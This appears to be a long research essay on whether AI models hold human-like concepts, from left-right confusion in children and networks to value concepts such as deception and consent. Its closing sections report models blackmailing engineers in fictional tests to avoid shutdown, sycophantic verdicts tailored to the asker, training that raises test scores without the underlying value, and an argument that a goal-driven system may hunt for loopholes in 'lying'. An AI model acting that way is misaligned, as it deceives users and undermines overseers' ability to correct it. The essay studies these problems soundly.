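Adults can have trouble with left and right too. Corballis quotes a letter in which Sigmund Freud recalled having to think, when young, about which hand was the right one, because "no organic feeling told me". Freud evidently had the concept but was slow to apply it. Tagami and Imaizumi (2021), in *Visual and Verbal Processes in Right-Left Confusion*, describe such confusion as a failure to turn what someone sees into the word "left" or "right". Their questionnaire suggested that two other abilities also play a part, turning the words back into positions and rotating things in the mind. But people's answers did not predict how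 well they did on orientation tests, so the evidence for these separate abilities is thin.

A model that makes the same mistake as people sometimes has a weaker grasp of the concept than one that doesn't. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) examined judgments about whether someone has broken a rule. A time limit can change people's judgments, but mentioning one in a prompt puts no pressure on a model, so a model that understands rules should ignore it. The human pattern was clearest in smaller models. The paper argues that the models that ignored the time limit may have shown the robustness we expect of someone who has the concept, even though their answers were less like people's.

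Vision research has a related problem. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) point out in *MindSet* that researchers often rate networks by how well they predict human errors or brain activity in response to ordinary photographs. A network that recognises objects by texture can do well on such a test even if people recognise them by shape, because texture and shape usually go together. In earlier work, two members of the team, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, found that some widely used scores of similarity to the brain depended more on the pictures' backgrounds than on the objects.

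Biscione and colleagues recommend "severe" tests, which a false claim would probably fail. Their toolbox covers 30 psychological findings, one of which involves reflection. The experimenter reverses only the top part of an object drawing from left to right, which spoils the overall shape but leaves most of the details intact. People become much worse at recognising the object, while networks typically do about as well as before.

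A shared error is stronger evidence of a shared cause when the error would be unlikely without one. Errors in naming b and d are weak evidence, because learners with quite different problems can all score about 50%.

The tilted flag described earlier works better because it allows four different mistakes. Suppose a learner usually remembers which way the pole leans but forgets which side the flag is on, so that 80% of its mistakes are reflections across the pole. A learner that picked wrong pictures at random would make that mistake 25% of the time. If eight of a model's ten mistakes are reflections across the pole, the result is

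(0.8 / 0.25)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.75)² ≈ 780

times as likely if the model forgets the side as it is if the model picks at random. This is strong evidence about which information the model loses. It is weaker evidence that the model loses it for the same reason as a person, since a different mechanism could lose the same information.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail it despite competence because of nerves. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose a human mind, defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions.

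Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers usually apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the tendency to overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

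Scientists who study animals have often made this mistake. An article in Asterisk recounts that gibbons seemed unable to use tools when experimenters laid the tools on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from flat surfaces. When the experimenters hung the same tools from a branch, the gibbons readily used them. Elephants at first failed the mirror test for self-recognition because the mirrors were too small.

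Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle for language models, and each could affect a test of left and right.

Some tasks demand a skill beyond the one being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better on this direct comparison, so answering a question about grammar was a separate difficulty. Similarly, researchers recovered left-right direction from a picture encoder by changing only the scoring rule.

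Giving people and models unequal instructions can have the same effect. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people outperformed models, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. Rudel and Teuber told children after every choice whether it was right, so a test that gives a model no feedback is not equivalent to theirs.

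A model may also have too little computation available. In an example that Millière and Rathkopf reproduce, someone making lamps from glow sticks has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model must say what was too big. An experimental model that could repeat its internal calculation chose "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Its early mistake therefore didn't show that it couldn't solve the problem.

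Finally, one process can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round, as on a clock. A network could learn a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until later training removed them. A vision-language model's bias towards the word "left" could similarly hide what it has recorded about a picture.

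The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a model's success because it works differently from a person. They argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method, but one that looks up memorised sums can't. Birds surprised scientists by being clever without a neocortex, the part of the brain associated with intelligence in mammals. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't deny that a model can tell left from right just because it relies on a position code, since it matters more whether the method works on new pictures.

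Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that we shouldn't treat every feature of them as a requirement. This is their reply to the possible objection that human thought is the only sensible standard, since models learn from what people write.

That reply supports the claim that a model has a real ability. But the conclusion of the argument from unlike errors is only that the model's concept of handedness differs from the human one, which could be true even if the model's concept is perfectly good. To answer that argument, we have to show that the model's failures come from obstacles, or that people sometimes fail in the same way.

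### The same test for people and networks

In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues published a nearly language-free test of 43 geometric concepts. Each item shows six pictures. Five share a property, such as containing parallel lines, and the person picks the one that doesn't. Guessing would score 16.7%. The concepts fall into seven classes. In one class, handed figures, one figure is the mirror image of the others, and the figures are turned to different angles.

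Wang and Varma gave the test to eight networks in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025). They took each network's representation of each picture from its last hidden layer and calculated its average similarity to the representations of the other five pictures. They counted the picture with the lowest average as the network's choice. They then compared the networks with Western children aged three to six, Western adults, and the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling.

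The table gives overall accuracy for some of the networks. The correlations show how much the same classes of concept were easy or hard for both a network and a group of people. A value of 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly across the seven classes.

| | Accuracy | Correlation with children | Correlation with Western adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western adults | 85.1% | – | – |
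| Munduruku | 65.3% | – | – |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 48.9% | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| ViT (transformer) | 46.7% | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 37.8% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Children aged three to six | 37.7% | – | – |
| ALIGN (trained on pictures with captions) | 24.4% | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The transformers look rather like young children, both in accuracy and in which problems were hardest for them. On handed figures, they did at least as well as the children but worse than the Munduruku or the Western adults.

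But that result is weak evidence about how the networks represent handedness. The class has only four items, so a network can score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% on it. Izard and Spelke found that young children make little use of handedness in this test, so a network can easily do as well as they do. The high correlations depend on all seven classes, so a network could achieve one without resembling children on handed figures.

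The researchers' rule for choosing an answer may also have hidden some of the networks' information about handedness. A child can deliberately ignore differences in angle, but the rule picks the picture that differs most overall. If rotating a figure changes a network's representation more than reflecting it does, the rule may pick the figure at the most unusual angle, even if the network also represents handedness.

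In a follow-up study, *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) tested whether a network improves in the way children do. They trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it after each of 90 passes through the pictures. They compared its progress with the scores of 400 people aged 6 to 51, counting two passes as one year of life.

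Overall, the network's scores rose along with people's (r = 0.50), though people always did much better. On handed figures, the network started low and barely improved, while people got better with age (r = −0.01). A standard learning curve accounted for about 33% of the variation in people's scores on these figures, but less than 1% in the network's.

The network also failed to improve on symmetrical figures and on geometric transformations such as rotation. Wang and Varma report that its development matched people's in the other four classes, but the evidence is weaker for metric properties such as distance (a correlation of 0.23) and topology (−0.05), because neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

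Wang and Varma suggest that people may be born with some grasp of handed figures or be taught about them, and that sorting photographs may be too narrow a task to teach a network about them. The explanation may be simpler, because the researchers flipped each training picture with a probability of one half, which rewarded the network for ignoring reflection. Someone would have to repeat the training without the flips to find out whether ordinary pictures can teach handedness.

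### Whether rotation is a separate skill

Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models*, gave an adapted version of the same test to 15 American adults and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took each item 20 times with the pictures in a different order each time. They suspected that the handed items were hard for the model because comparing the figures required rotating them first. To test this, they made new versions of two handed items and two items about distance, in which all six pictures had the same tilt of 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

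Rotation made little difference to the adults. When every picture was at 90 degrees, the model did nearly as well as the adults. It did worse at the other fixed tilts and very badly at random angles. The Munduruku had scored about 60% on the original handed items, which also used random angles.

The model could find the mirror image once the researchers removed the need to rotate, which looks like a clear case of auxiliary oversight. But an obstacle is auxiliary only if it is independent of the ability being tested, and rotation is closely connected with handedness. A person who could pick out the left glove only when both gloves pointed upwards would have an incomplete concept of a left glove.

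The version without rotation may also be too easy. If five figures look the same and one is reversed, a model can find the odd one by detecting that one picture differs from the rest, without identifying the difference as one of handedness.

On the other hand, nobody has to rotate a figure to work out its handedness. The path from the top of a b to its foot and then to its bowl runs anticlockwise at any angle. A model that used this rule but sometimes got the bowl's position wrong would have the concept and sometimes misapply it, while a model with no method that works at every angle would lack part of the concept. The scores can't show which is true of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model is also old, so the experiment is more useful for designing tests than for judging current models.

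### When failures are unpredictable

People who depend on a model may not care whether it has competence it fails to show. Suppose a machine sorts gloves into left and right and gets 3% of them wrong. If every mistake involves a glove lying at a steep angle, workers can straighten the gloves first. If nobody can find a pattern in the mistakes, workers have to check every glove. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the errors are easy to work around only in the first.

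Human mistakes about left and right are fairly predictable. A teacher knows that a six-year-old may confuse b with d but is unlikely to confuse b with k, and that mistakes are more likely when the child writes from memory. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can show whether a person understands something because human mistakes are predictable. A model that fails in unfamiliar ways may have a concept close to ours in some technical sense, but for practical purposes we can't treat it as the human concept.

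Unpredictable failure is a good reason not to rely on a model, but it doesn't show that the model's concept is alien. A nervous student may also fail unpredictably, and failures can look random until someone discovers the cause. Gemini's mistakes on handed figures would have been hard to predict before anyone controlled for rotation. They were easier to predict afterwards, although the model had not changed. So the same concept can become safer to rely on as people learn more about when it fails.

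### Comparing the errors item by item

The next table compares machines with each part of the human error signature described earlier. It separates networks that only process pictures from vision-language models.

| Human pattern | Picture networks | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Young children confuse a shape with its reflection more than with an equal rotation | Untested with matched half-turns | Untested: published scores don't sort wrong answers this way |
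| Left–right pairs are harder than up–down pairs | Match, though flipped training pictures may explain part of it | Untested: expectations about what is usual distort the up–down results |
| The difficulty falls with age | Mismatch: ResNet-50 barely improved on handed figures | Untested: newer models do better, but they are different learners |
| Errors are rare with the shape in view and common from memory or when naming | Untested: these networks have no such tasks | Untested: tests of matching and naming used different pictures |
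| Adults recognise a reversed photograph about as readily as the original | Loose match: AlexNet's later layers respond similarly to a picture and its reflection | Untested |
| With tilted objects, adults mostly reflect across the object's own axis, and young children also reflect left to right | Untested | Untested |

Most of the comparison is missing, especially for vision-language models, the ones that use the words "left" and "right". Without it, neither argument can establish much. The two matches are also weak support for the argument from shared errors, because flipped training pictures may partly explain both.

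The evidence for a mismatch is not much stronger. It comes from one network and four test items, and flipped pictures could also explain it. The chemistry networks eventually learned handedness, as children do, but their task did not involve vision.

One entry hints that a vision-language model might resemble a child. Small models that made many left–right mistakes often seemed to have recorded the direction correctly, like a child who traces a b but calls it "dee". To check this resemblance, researchers would need to test one model on both matching and naming the same shapes.

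### Immature or alien

In the abstract of *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a January 2026 talk, the speaker proposes applying to AI the methods that scientists developed to study animals, infants, people whose minds develop unusually and people with brain injuries. The speaker concludes that current models succeed and fail in ways that differ from all natural intelligence. These differences, the speaker adds, highlight features of human thought and language that most earlier research overlooked, and that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

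The opposite view is that models fail the way an immature learner does. The transformers that resembled young children on the odd-one-out test support this view. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports it more indirectly. It tested language models with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model gets a description and must supply the word, and found that learning to predict text was enough to produce representations organised much like human concepts. Models with more human-like organisation also did better on a range of other tasks.

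These findings don't directly contradict the talk, because a model could organise its concepts as people do and still make errors in applying them that no person would make. But the two views predict different things as models improve.

If models are immature learners, their errors should disappear in roughly the order that children's do. Weaker models should resemble younger children, and stronger ones older children. The last errors to remain should be those that adults still make, such as reflecting a tilted object across its own axis.

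If machine concepts are very different from human ones, average scores may rise just as fast as they would if the concepts matched, but the remaining errors should include some that any seven-year-old would avoid. Progress on one task should also be a poor predictor of progress on another task that people learn at about the same time.

The odd-one-out results partly support both views. The transformers did slightly better than young children and had a similar pattern of strengths, as an immature learner would. EfficientNet scored about the same as the children overall, but its pattern of strengths was closer to that of adults. ALIGN had the lowest score of all and still resembled the children more than EfficientNet did. All these networks are hard to place on a single scale from immature to mature. With only seven classes, though, the correlations are rough, and some of these differences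 could be due to chance.

Models also seem to have learned left-right tasks in an unusual order. Piaget's children could identify the hands of a person facing them about three years before they could describe the order of three objects in a row. Small vision-language models from 2025 could say which of two objects in a simple photograph was further to the left, while much larger models from the same year still often confused a facing person's left and right hands or eyes. This slightly favours the alien view. But describing how two objects are arranged is easier than Piaget's task with three, and children, unlike the models, start with the advantage of having a left hand of their own.

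### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would give children, adults and networks the same new shapes and record which wrong answers each group chose. Flags on leaning poles would work well. The experiment should include hundreds of them to avoid judging a concept from a single item. All three groups should get the same examples beforehand and the same feedback.

Each participant would do a matching task and a naming task with the same flags. In the matching task, they would see one flag and find the same one in a set, where the flags are sometimes all at one angle and sometimes at different angles. In the naming task, they would learn one made-up word for a flag and another for its mirror image, then apply the words to new examples. Together, the results would help show what a learner is missing.

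| What the learner lacks | Matching at one angle | Matching at different angles | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record of handedness | Guesses between mirror images | Guesses between mirror images | Guesses |
| A method that works at every angle | Correct | Often wrong | Correct only at familiar angles |
| A link between direction and name | Correct | Correct | Guesses |
| Only the right way round for the two names | Correct | Correct | Always wrong, until someone corrects it |

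Memory is harder to match because a vision-language model can usually still use a picture from earlier in the conversation, whereas an experimenter can take a flag away from a child. One solution is for the experimenter to have the model describe the flag, then remove the picture and ask the model to choose using only the description. This tests whether the description preserves the flag's direction, which is related to the child's task but not the same.

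The researchers would test the networks repeatedly throughout training and the same children every few months. They would also train two copies of each network, one with flipped pictures and one without. If only the copy trained with flipped pictures confused mirror images, the confusion would come from the engineering habit of adding such pictures to the training data, and would not be evidence that the network's concepts match human ones.

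Even identical choices wouldn't prove that people and networks reach them in the same way. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a similar caution about a different ability, working out what other people are thinking, in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They had people and language models play simple strategy games, then fitted several competing models of the player's reasoning to each sequence of choices. GPT-5 earned about as many points as people did in one of the games, but the researchers compared the players' reasoning using the fitted models rather than the points. The same approach would work with flags. One model could assume that the learner sometimes loses track of which way the pole leans, another that it loses track of which side the flag is on, and a third that it treats all reflections alike.

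The immature-learner view would pass a severe test if a network trained without flips at first mistakenly chose both left–right reflections and reflections across the pole, and later chose mostly reflections across the pole. The test would be severe because nothing in the training would obviously produce that sequence. The alien view would gain support if the network instead kept choosing half-turns or unrelated flags long after it had learned to match upright flags.

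The main difficulty is getting copies of a model saved throughout its training. Wang and Varma chose ResNet-50 for their study of development even though two transformers had resembled children more closely. They could not find such copies of the transformers and could not afford to train new ones.

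## What this implies for concepts used to state values

Confusing two flags in an experiment is harmless, but companies use words such as "harm", "consent" and "deceive" to tell their models how to behave. A model can follow a rule against deceiving people only if it recognises which cases count as deceiving.

### How a rule depends on its concepts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes what Claude does. Under one clause on honesty, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The clause covers false impressions Claude creates on purpose, even with technically true statements.

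Suppose a shop uses a model trained on a clause against deceiving customers, and a customer asks whether a heater is safe. The model replies that nobody has complained about the heater this year, although it has information that the heater went on sale this morning. If the model's concept of deceiving covers only false sentences, it will not classify this answer as deceptive, however strongly it is committed to the clause. The clause also has a direction, since a model breaks it by deceiving a customer but not by being deceived by one.

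The same problem affects any value specification, whether a statement, a reward or a set of examples. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines need to share concepts before they can share values. They point out that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could therefore both want equal shares and still disagree about which shares are equal. The paper also mentions an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its answers would look correct until someone showed it a wolf on grass.

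### Inferring values while assuming the wrong concepts

A machine can also learn what a person values by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal argument that the machine gets those values wrong when it misjudges how the person represents the situation.

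In their setup, a reward function R gives the value a person places on each action in each situation, and a transition function T gives the probability of each result of an action. The machine sees the person's path, ζ, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which rewards would best explain it:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) × P(R)

The last term is how likely each R seemed beforehand. The standard method assumes that the person plans with the true T. But people simplify, so they may plan with a different version, T̃, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. They propose inferring both together:

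P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked.

Suppose a machine watches Alice make three trips. On the first, she can reach both the bakery and the restaurant by street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that people choose their favourite 90% of the time when they think they can reach both places, and that when they think they can reach only one, they go there.

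| Alice's favourite | Does she know about the building? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method considers only the first two rows. If both favourites seemed equally likely beforehand, it gives the bakery a probability of 0.009/0.09, or 10%. The joint method, which starts with all four rows equally likely, gives it 0.909/1.09, or 83%. More data makes the standard method worse. If the same three trips are repeated, its probability for the bakery falls to 1.2%, while the joint method's rises to 98%.

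The joint method still needs an informative case. If the machine saw only the two trips to the restaurant, it would assign a probability of about 36% to the person preferring the bakery, because someone who doesn't know about the building would go to the restaurant whichever place they preferred.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a machine could do by ignoring construals:

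γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward, γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and D is the largest difference between T and T̃ for any action. If Alice is certain that an open door is locked, D is 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 180. But total reward must be between −10 and 10, so two machines' totals can't differ by more than 20. The formula shows what increases the risk, but not how bad the result would be for a mistake this large.

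The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real. Rane and colleagues used three mazes in which some blocks had gaps, called notches, that a simulated person might not notice. In the hardest scenario, the person preferred a pink goal but missed the notches, so they reached it in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the person preferred the yellow goal. The joint method inferred the correct preference, and it did about as well as the standard method when the person had noticed the notches.

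The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each traveller preferred and whether the traveller had noticed the notches. In the hardest scenario 70% got the preference right, and in the other three 98% or 99% did. Their answers followed the joint method more closely than the standard one (correlations of 0.97 and 0.76). These correlations are rough because there were only four scenarios. The instructions had warned participants that travellers might miss the notches, so the experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's construal, but not that they do so without a hint.

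Alice's mistake is arguably a false belief about a door rather than a missing concept. Either can change the T̃ a person plans with, so the mathematics does not distinguish them. A harder problem is that the researchers gave the joint method a short list of possible construals, but nobody can list every way a person might understand "harm". Rane and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that a simple hard-coded model would not be enough in real settings.

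### From mirror images to swapped roles

Some value concepts depend on who is in which role. Swapping the roles is a little like reflecting a letter, because "Anna deceived Ben" and "Ben deceived Anna" involve the same people, act and words but call for opposite judgments about who did wrong. Consent works similarly. When a patient permits a doctor to operate, only the patient has given consent.

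| | Reflecting a b | Swapping the roles in "Anna deceived Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Every length and angle | The people, the act and the words |
| What changes | Handedness | Who deceived whom |
| A summary that loses the difference | The total amount of ink | An unordered list of the words |
| What tells a learner which is which | An anchor outside the description | What each person knows, does and ends up believing |

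This is only an analogy, and it breaks down in the last row. If every text in the world swapped the directions "left" and "right", someone who had only the texts could never find out, for the same reason that Gardner's distant listeners couldn't learn which hand to raise. But a reader would soon notice if every text swapped "deceiver" and "deceived", because the person called the deceiver would now be the one who ended up with a false belief. People write about lies and injuries constantly, and their descriptions distinguish the two roles in many ways. A model's trouble with left and right is therefore weak evidence that it will have trouble with deception.

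Not every value concept has roles to swap, either. An earthquake can harm a town without anyone having done wrong.

A model with an accurate concept of a deceiver can still misidentify the deceiver in a particular case. It has to match each name to a role, and the names may be far apart in a long story or appear in an unusual order. This is a separate ability, and researchers have tested it directly.

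### Do models confuse who did what to whom?

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a version that had the same meaning but different grammar ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that kept the grammar but swapped the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). People rated the same-meaning version as more similar to the original. In four small language models, the internal representation of the role-swapped version was more similar to that of the original.

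That resembles mirror-image confusion, but overall similarity doesn't show what a model can work out. In one of the four models, the researchers found attention heads that reliably tracked the roles regardless of the grammar. All four were also old models trained only to predict words, not to follow instructions.

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested newer models with 192 pictures of a person in red and a person in blue, with one doing something to the other, such as pushing or feeding them. It asked each model who was acting in the picture, who was acting in a sentence, and whether the sentence matched the picture. The sentences were in six languages. The table shows results for sentences that name the person being acted on before the person acting, such as "Blue is pushed by red". Guessing would score 50%.

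| Model and language | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Matching the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, Japanese | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, German | 99.4% | 36.4% | 18.8% |

These two failures have different causes. InternVL3.5-8B could identify the roles in both the picture and the sentence, but it accepted 90.3% of the sentences that didn't match. When the researchers adjusted its threshold for accepting a sentence, its accuracy rose to 87.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored well below chance at matching, which suggests it often took the first person named to be the one acting. The newer Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in every language, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generally scored high. The best recent models can do this task, at least with simple pictures and short sentences.

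Familiar verbs may make such tests easier. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used an invented verb, "blorked", in active and passive sentences. People's accuracy did not reliably differ between the two, but the models did worse on the passives. This suggests that some of the models' ability to tell who did what to whom depends on having seen each verb in many sentences. This dependence matters more for new kinds of wrongdoing that have hardly been written about than for a common verb such as "deceive".

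Expectations about who usually does what can also mislead a model. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), some models tended to misread implausible sentences as plausible ones when they had to do a second task while reading. A model with this weakness might correctly read an ordinary report of a nurse harming a patient but reverse the roles when a patient harms a nurse.

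There is little evidence about role swaps with value words. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026), for example, tested a model that matches pictures with captions. One caption was "A plant was harmed by another organism", and the other swapped the roles. The model picked the right caption for each picture but failed to pick the right picture for each caption. It passed both tests after the researchers removed from its representations what the two captions had in common. As with left and right, the model had recorded the difference but didn't always use it.

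### The same conflict from both sides

A model can also follow the roles correctly and still let its verdict depend on who is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used 1,000 conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model judged whether the narrator was at fault in two versions of each conflict, one told by the person the forum had cleared and one told by the other party.

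When the narrator changes, the verdict on the narrator should change too. If Anna wronged Ben, then "you were not at fault" is right for Ben and wrong for Anna. In the terms used earlier for reflection, the answer should be equivariant, and a model that clears both narrators gives an invariant one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 82.3% of cases through its API but in only 43.0% in its consumer app. ChatGPT cleared both 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through its API.

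Such large differences between two ways of using a model suggest that a missing concept isn't the main cause. The model may tailor its answers to please whoever is asking. The narrators may also describe the conflict differently, each leaving out what makes them look bad. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also found that models judged the same actions differently when replying to the user than when evaluating them independently.

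van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept the narrator's side of the story but changed how it was told. They rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. Small changes, such as adding an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of 4% to 13% by which the models disagreed with themselves on the same text. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's style, altered 24.3%. The rewriting changed the tone as well as the viewpoint, so the result doesn't isolate viewpoint. But the same person had still done the same thing, and a rule about harm should give the same answer.

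### Whether learners converge on the same concepts

There is also reason to expect machines to acquire human concepts without much special effort. Kaj_Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, suggested that there may be a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that different learners would tend to find it. The evidence included word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", although nobody programmed that relation. Kaj_Sotala raised the objection that these programs may only be copying human categories, since they learn from human language. Copying them could be just as good for safety, though.

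The essay also proposed checking the result by recording a person's brain activity and a machine's internal activity for the same concepts. Researchers could then test whether a translation between the two, learned from some concepts, works for others. They could even train the machine to make its representations more similar to the person's.

A more general version of this view holds that the world itself has natural categories, such as kinds of animal, that any capable learner will discover. Monkeys and vision networks both come to treat left and right profiles alike, which fits this view. But some categories exist only because people made them, such as the letters b and d. Valid consent also depends partly on human conventions, such as the legal age for signing a contract. A learner could discover every natural category and still need to learn the human-made ones from people or their writing.

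Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind the data. The researchers gave Wikipedia pictures to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models, then compared which items each model treated as similar. The more capable the models were, the more they agreed. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who has advised three of the four researchers, objects that the pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, unlike most data.

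Later work narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a model's size and number of layers can inflate measures of similarity. After correcting for this, it found little evidence that the overall arrangement of representations converges, but different models still had the same items as close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that models match more in which items are neighbours than in how far apart those items are.

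Agreement between models about neighbours would not show whether they distinguish swapped roles. "Anna deceived Ben" and "Ben deceived Anna" could be close neighbours in every model because they involve the same people and the same kind of act. Two models could then agree perfectly on this measure even if only one could identify who deceived whom.

Researchers can also try to make representations more human. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a method developed at Google DeepMind. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models picked the cat because of superficial features such as the background. The researchers trained a small addition to one vision model on people's choices, used the adapted model to produce millions of similar choices about a million pictures, and trained other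 models on those choices. The resulting models agreed with people much more often. They were also better at learning a category from one picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

This is good evidence that closer agreement with people can make a model more reliable, but that agreement may not help with direction. People's judgments about which objects are similar contain little information about which way an object faces, and none about who deceived whom. Copying those judgments could even strengthen a model's tendency to treat reflections alike.

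Matching people's judgments isn't always the right goal either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for a human tendency to think less of a victim who had consented to something beforehand. None of the models showed this tendency, though they did show other human biases. A company that wants its model to respect consent would not want to train this tendency into it.

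### Whether safety needs human concepts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system might be safe without concepts much like ours. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that current methods will produce AI with strange motives and that such AI, once powerful enough, will destroy humanity. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in a system that pursued them over the long term with enormous power. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but it doesn't have to agree with people about every possible case. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would make.

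This is a strong argument against requiring a perfect match between machine and human concepts, because a model could have an odd idea of deception in far-fetched cases and still never deceive its users. But instructions themselves consist of concepts, so to safely follow an instruction not to deceive, a model must understand "deceive" correctly wherever the instruction applies. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives.

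He also argues that a system that is trying hard to achieve a goal, and isn't allowed to lie, will look for a way to achieve it that doesn't count as lying. The more it searches, the more likely it is to find a case where its concept of lying differs from ours. An image classifier that makes occasional mistakes doesn't have this problem, because nothing is searching for the pictures it gets wrong.

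### Grasping a concept and being moved by it

A model may know what deception is and deceive people anyway. Carlsmith points out that language models learn what words such as "honesty" mean very early in training, but may not be motivated by the values those words name. So a correct answer about who deceived whom doesn't show whether the model will deceive someone when that would help it finish a task.

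*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found a similar separation in medical decisions. Models and people gave similar ratings of how responsible patients were for harmful behaviour, but the models refused to act on those ratings. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model could consistently rate a patient as responsible for an illness and treat that as irrelevant to who gets a kidney. But the study shows that a model's judgments and its actions need to be tested separately.

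Anthropic's research on training supports the same distinction. Its earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an older Claude model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on it, but not on separate audits.

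In the advice training, the model learned from situations in which somebody else had to choose, and then behaved better when it had to choose for itself. It presumably already knew what blackmail was, so the training probably changed how much that knowledge affected its actions, although it may also have made its concept of blackmail more precise. The direct training shows that a good score can mislead, because a model can learn how to behave in a particular kind of test without learning the value behind it.

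Examples of good behaviour may also be consistent with more than one value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of that behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. The machine watching Alice faced the same problem, because her trips to the restaurant fitted more than one preference.

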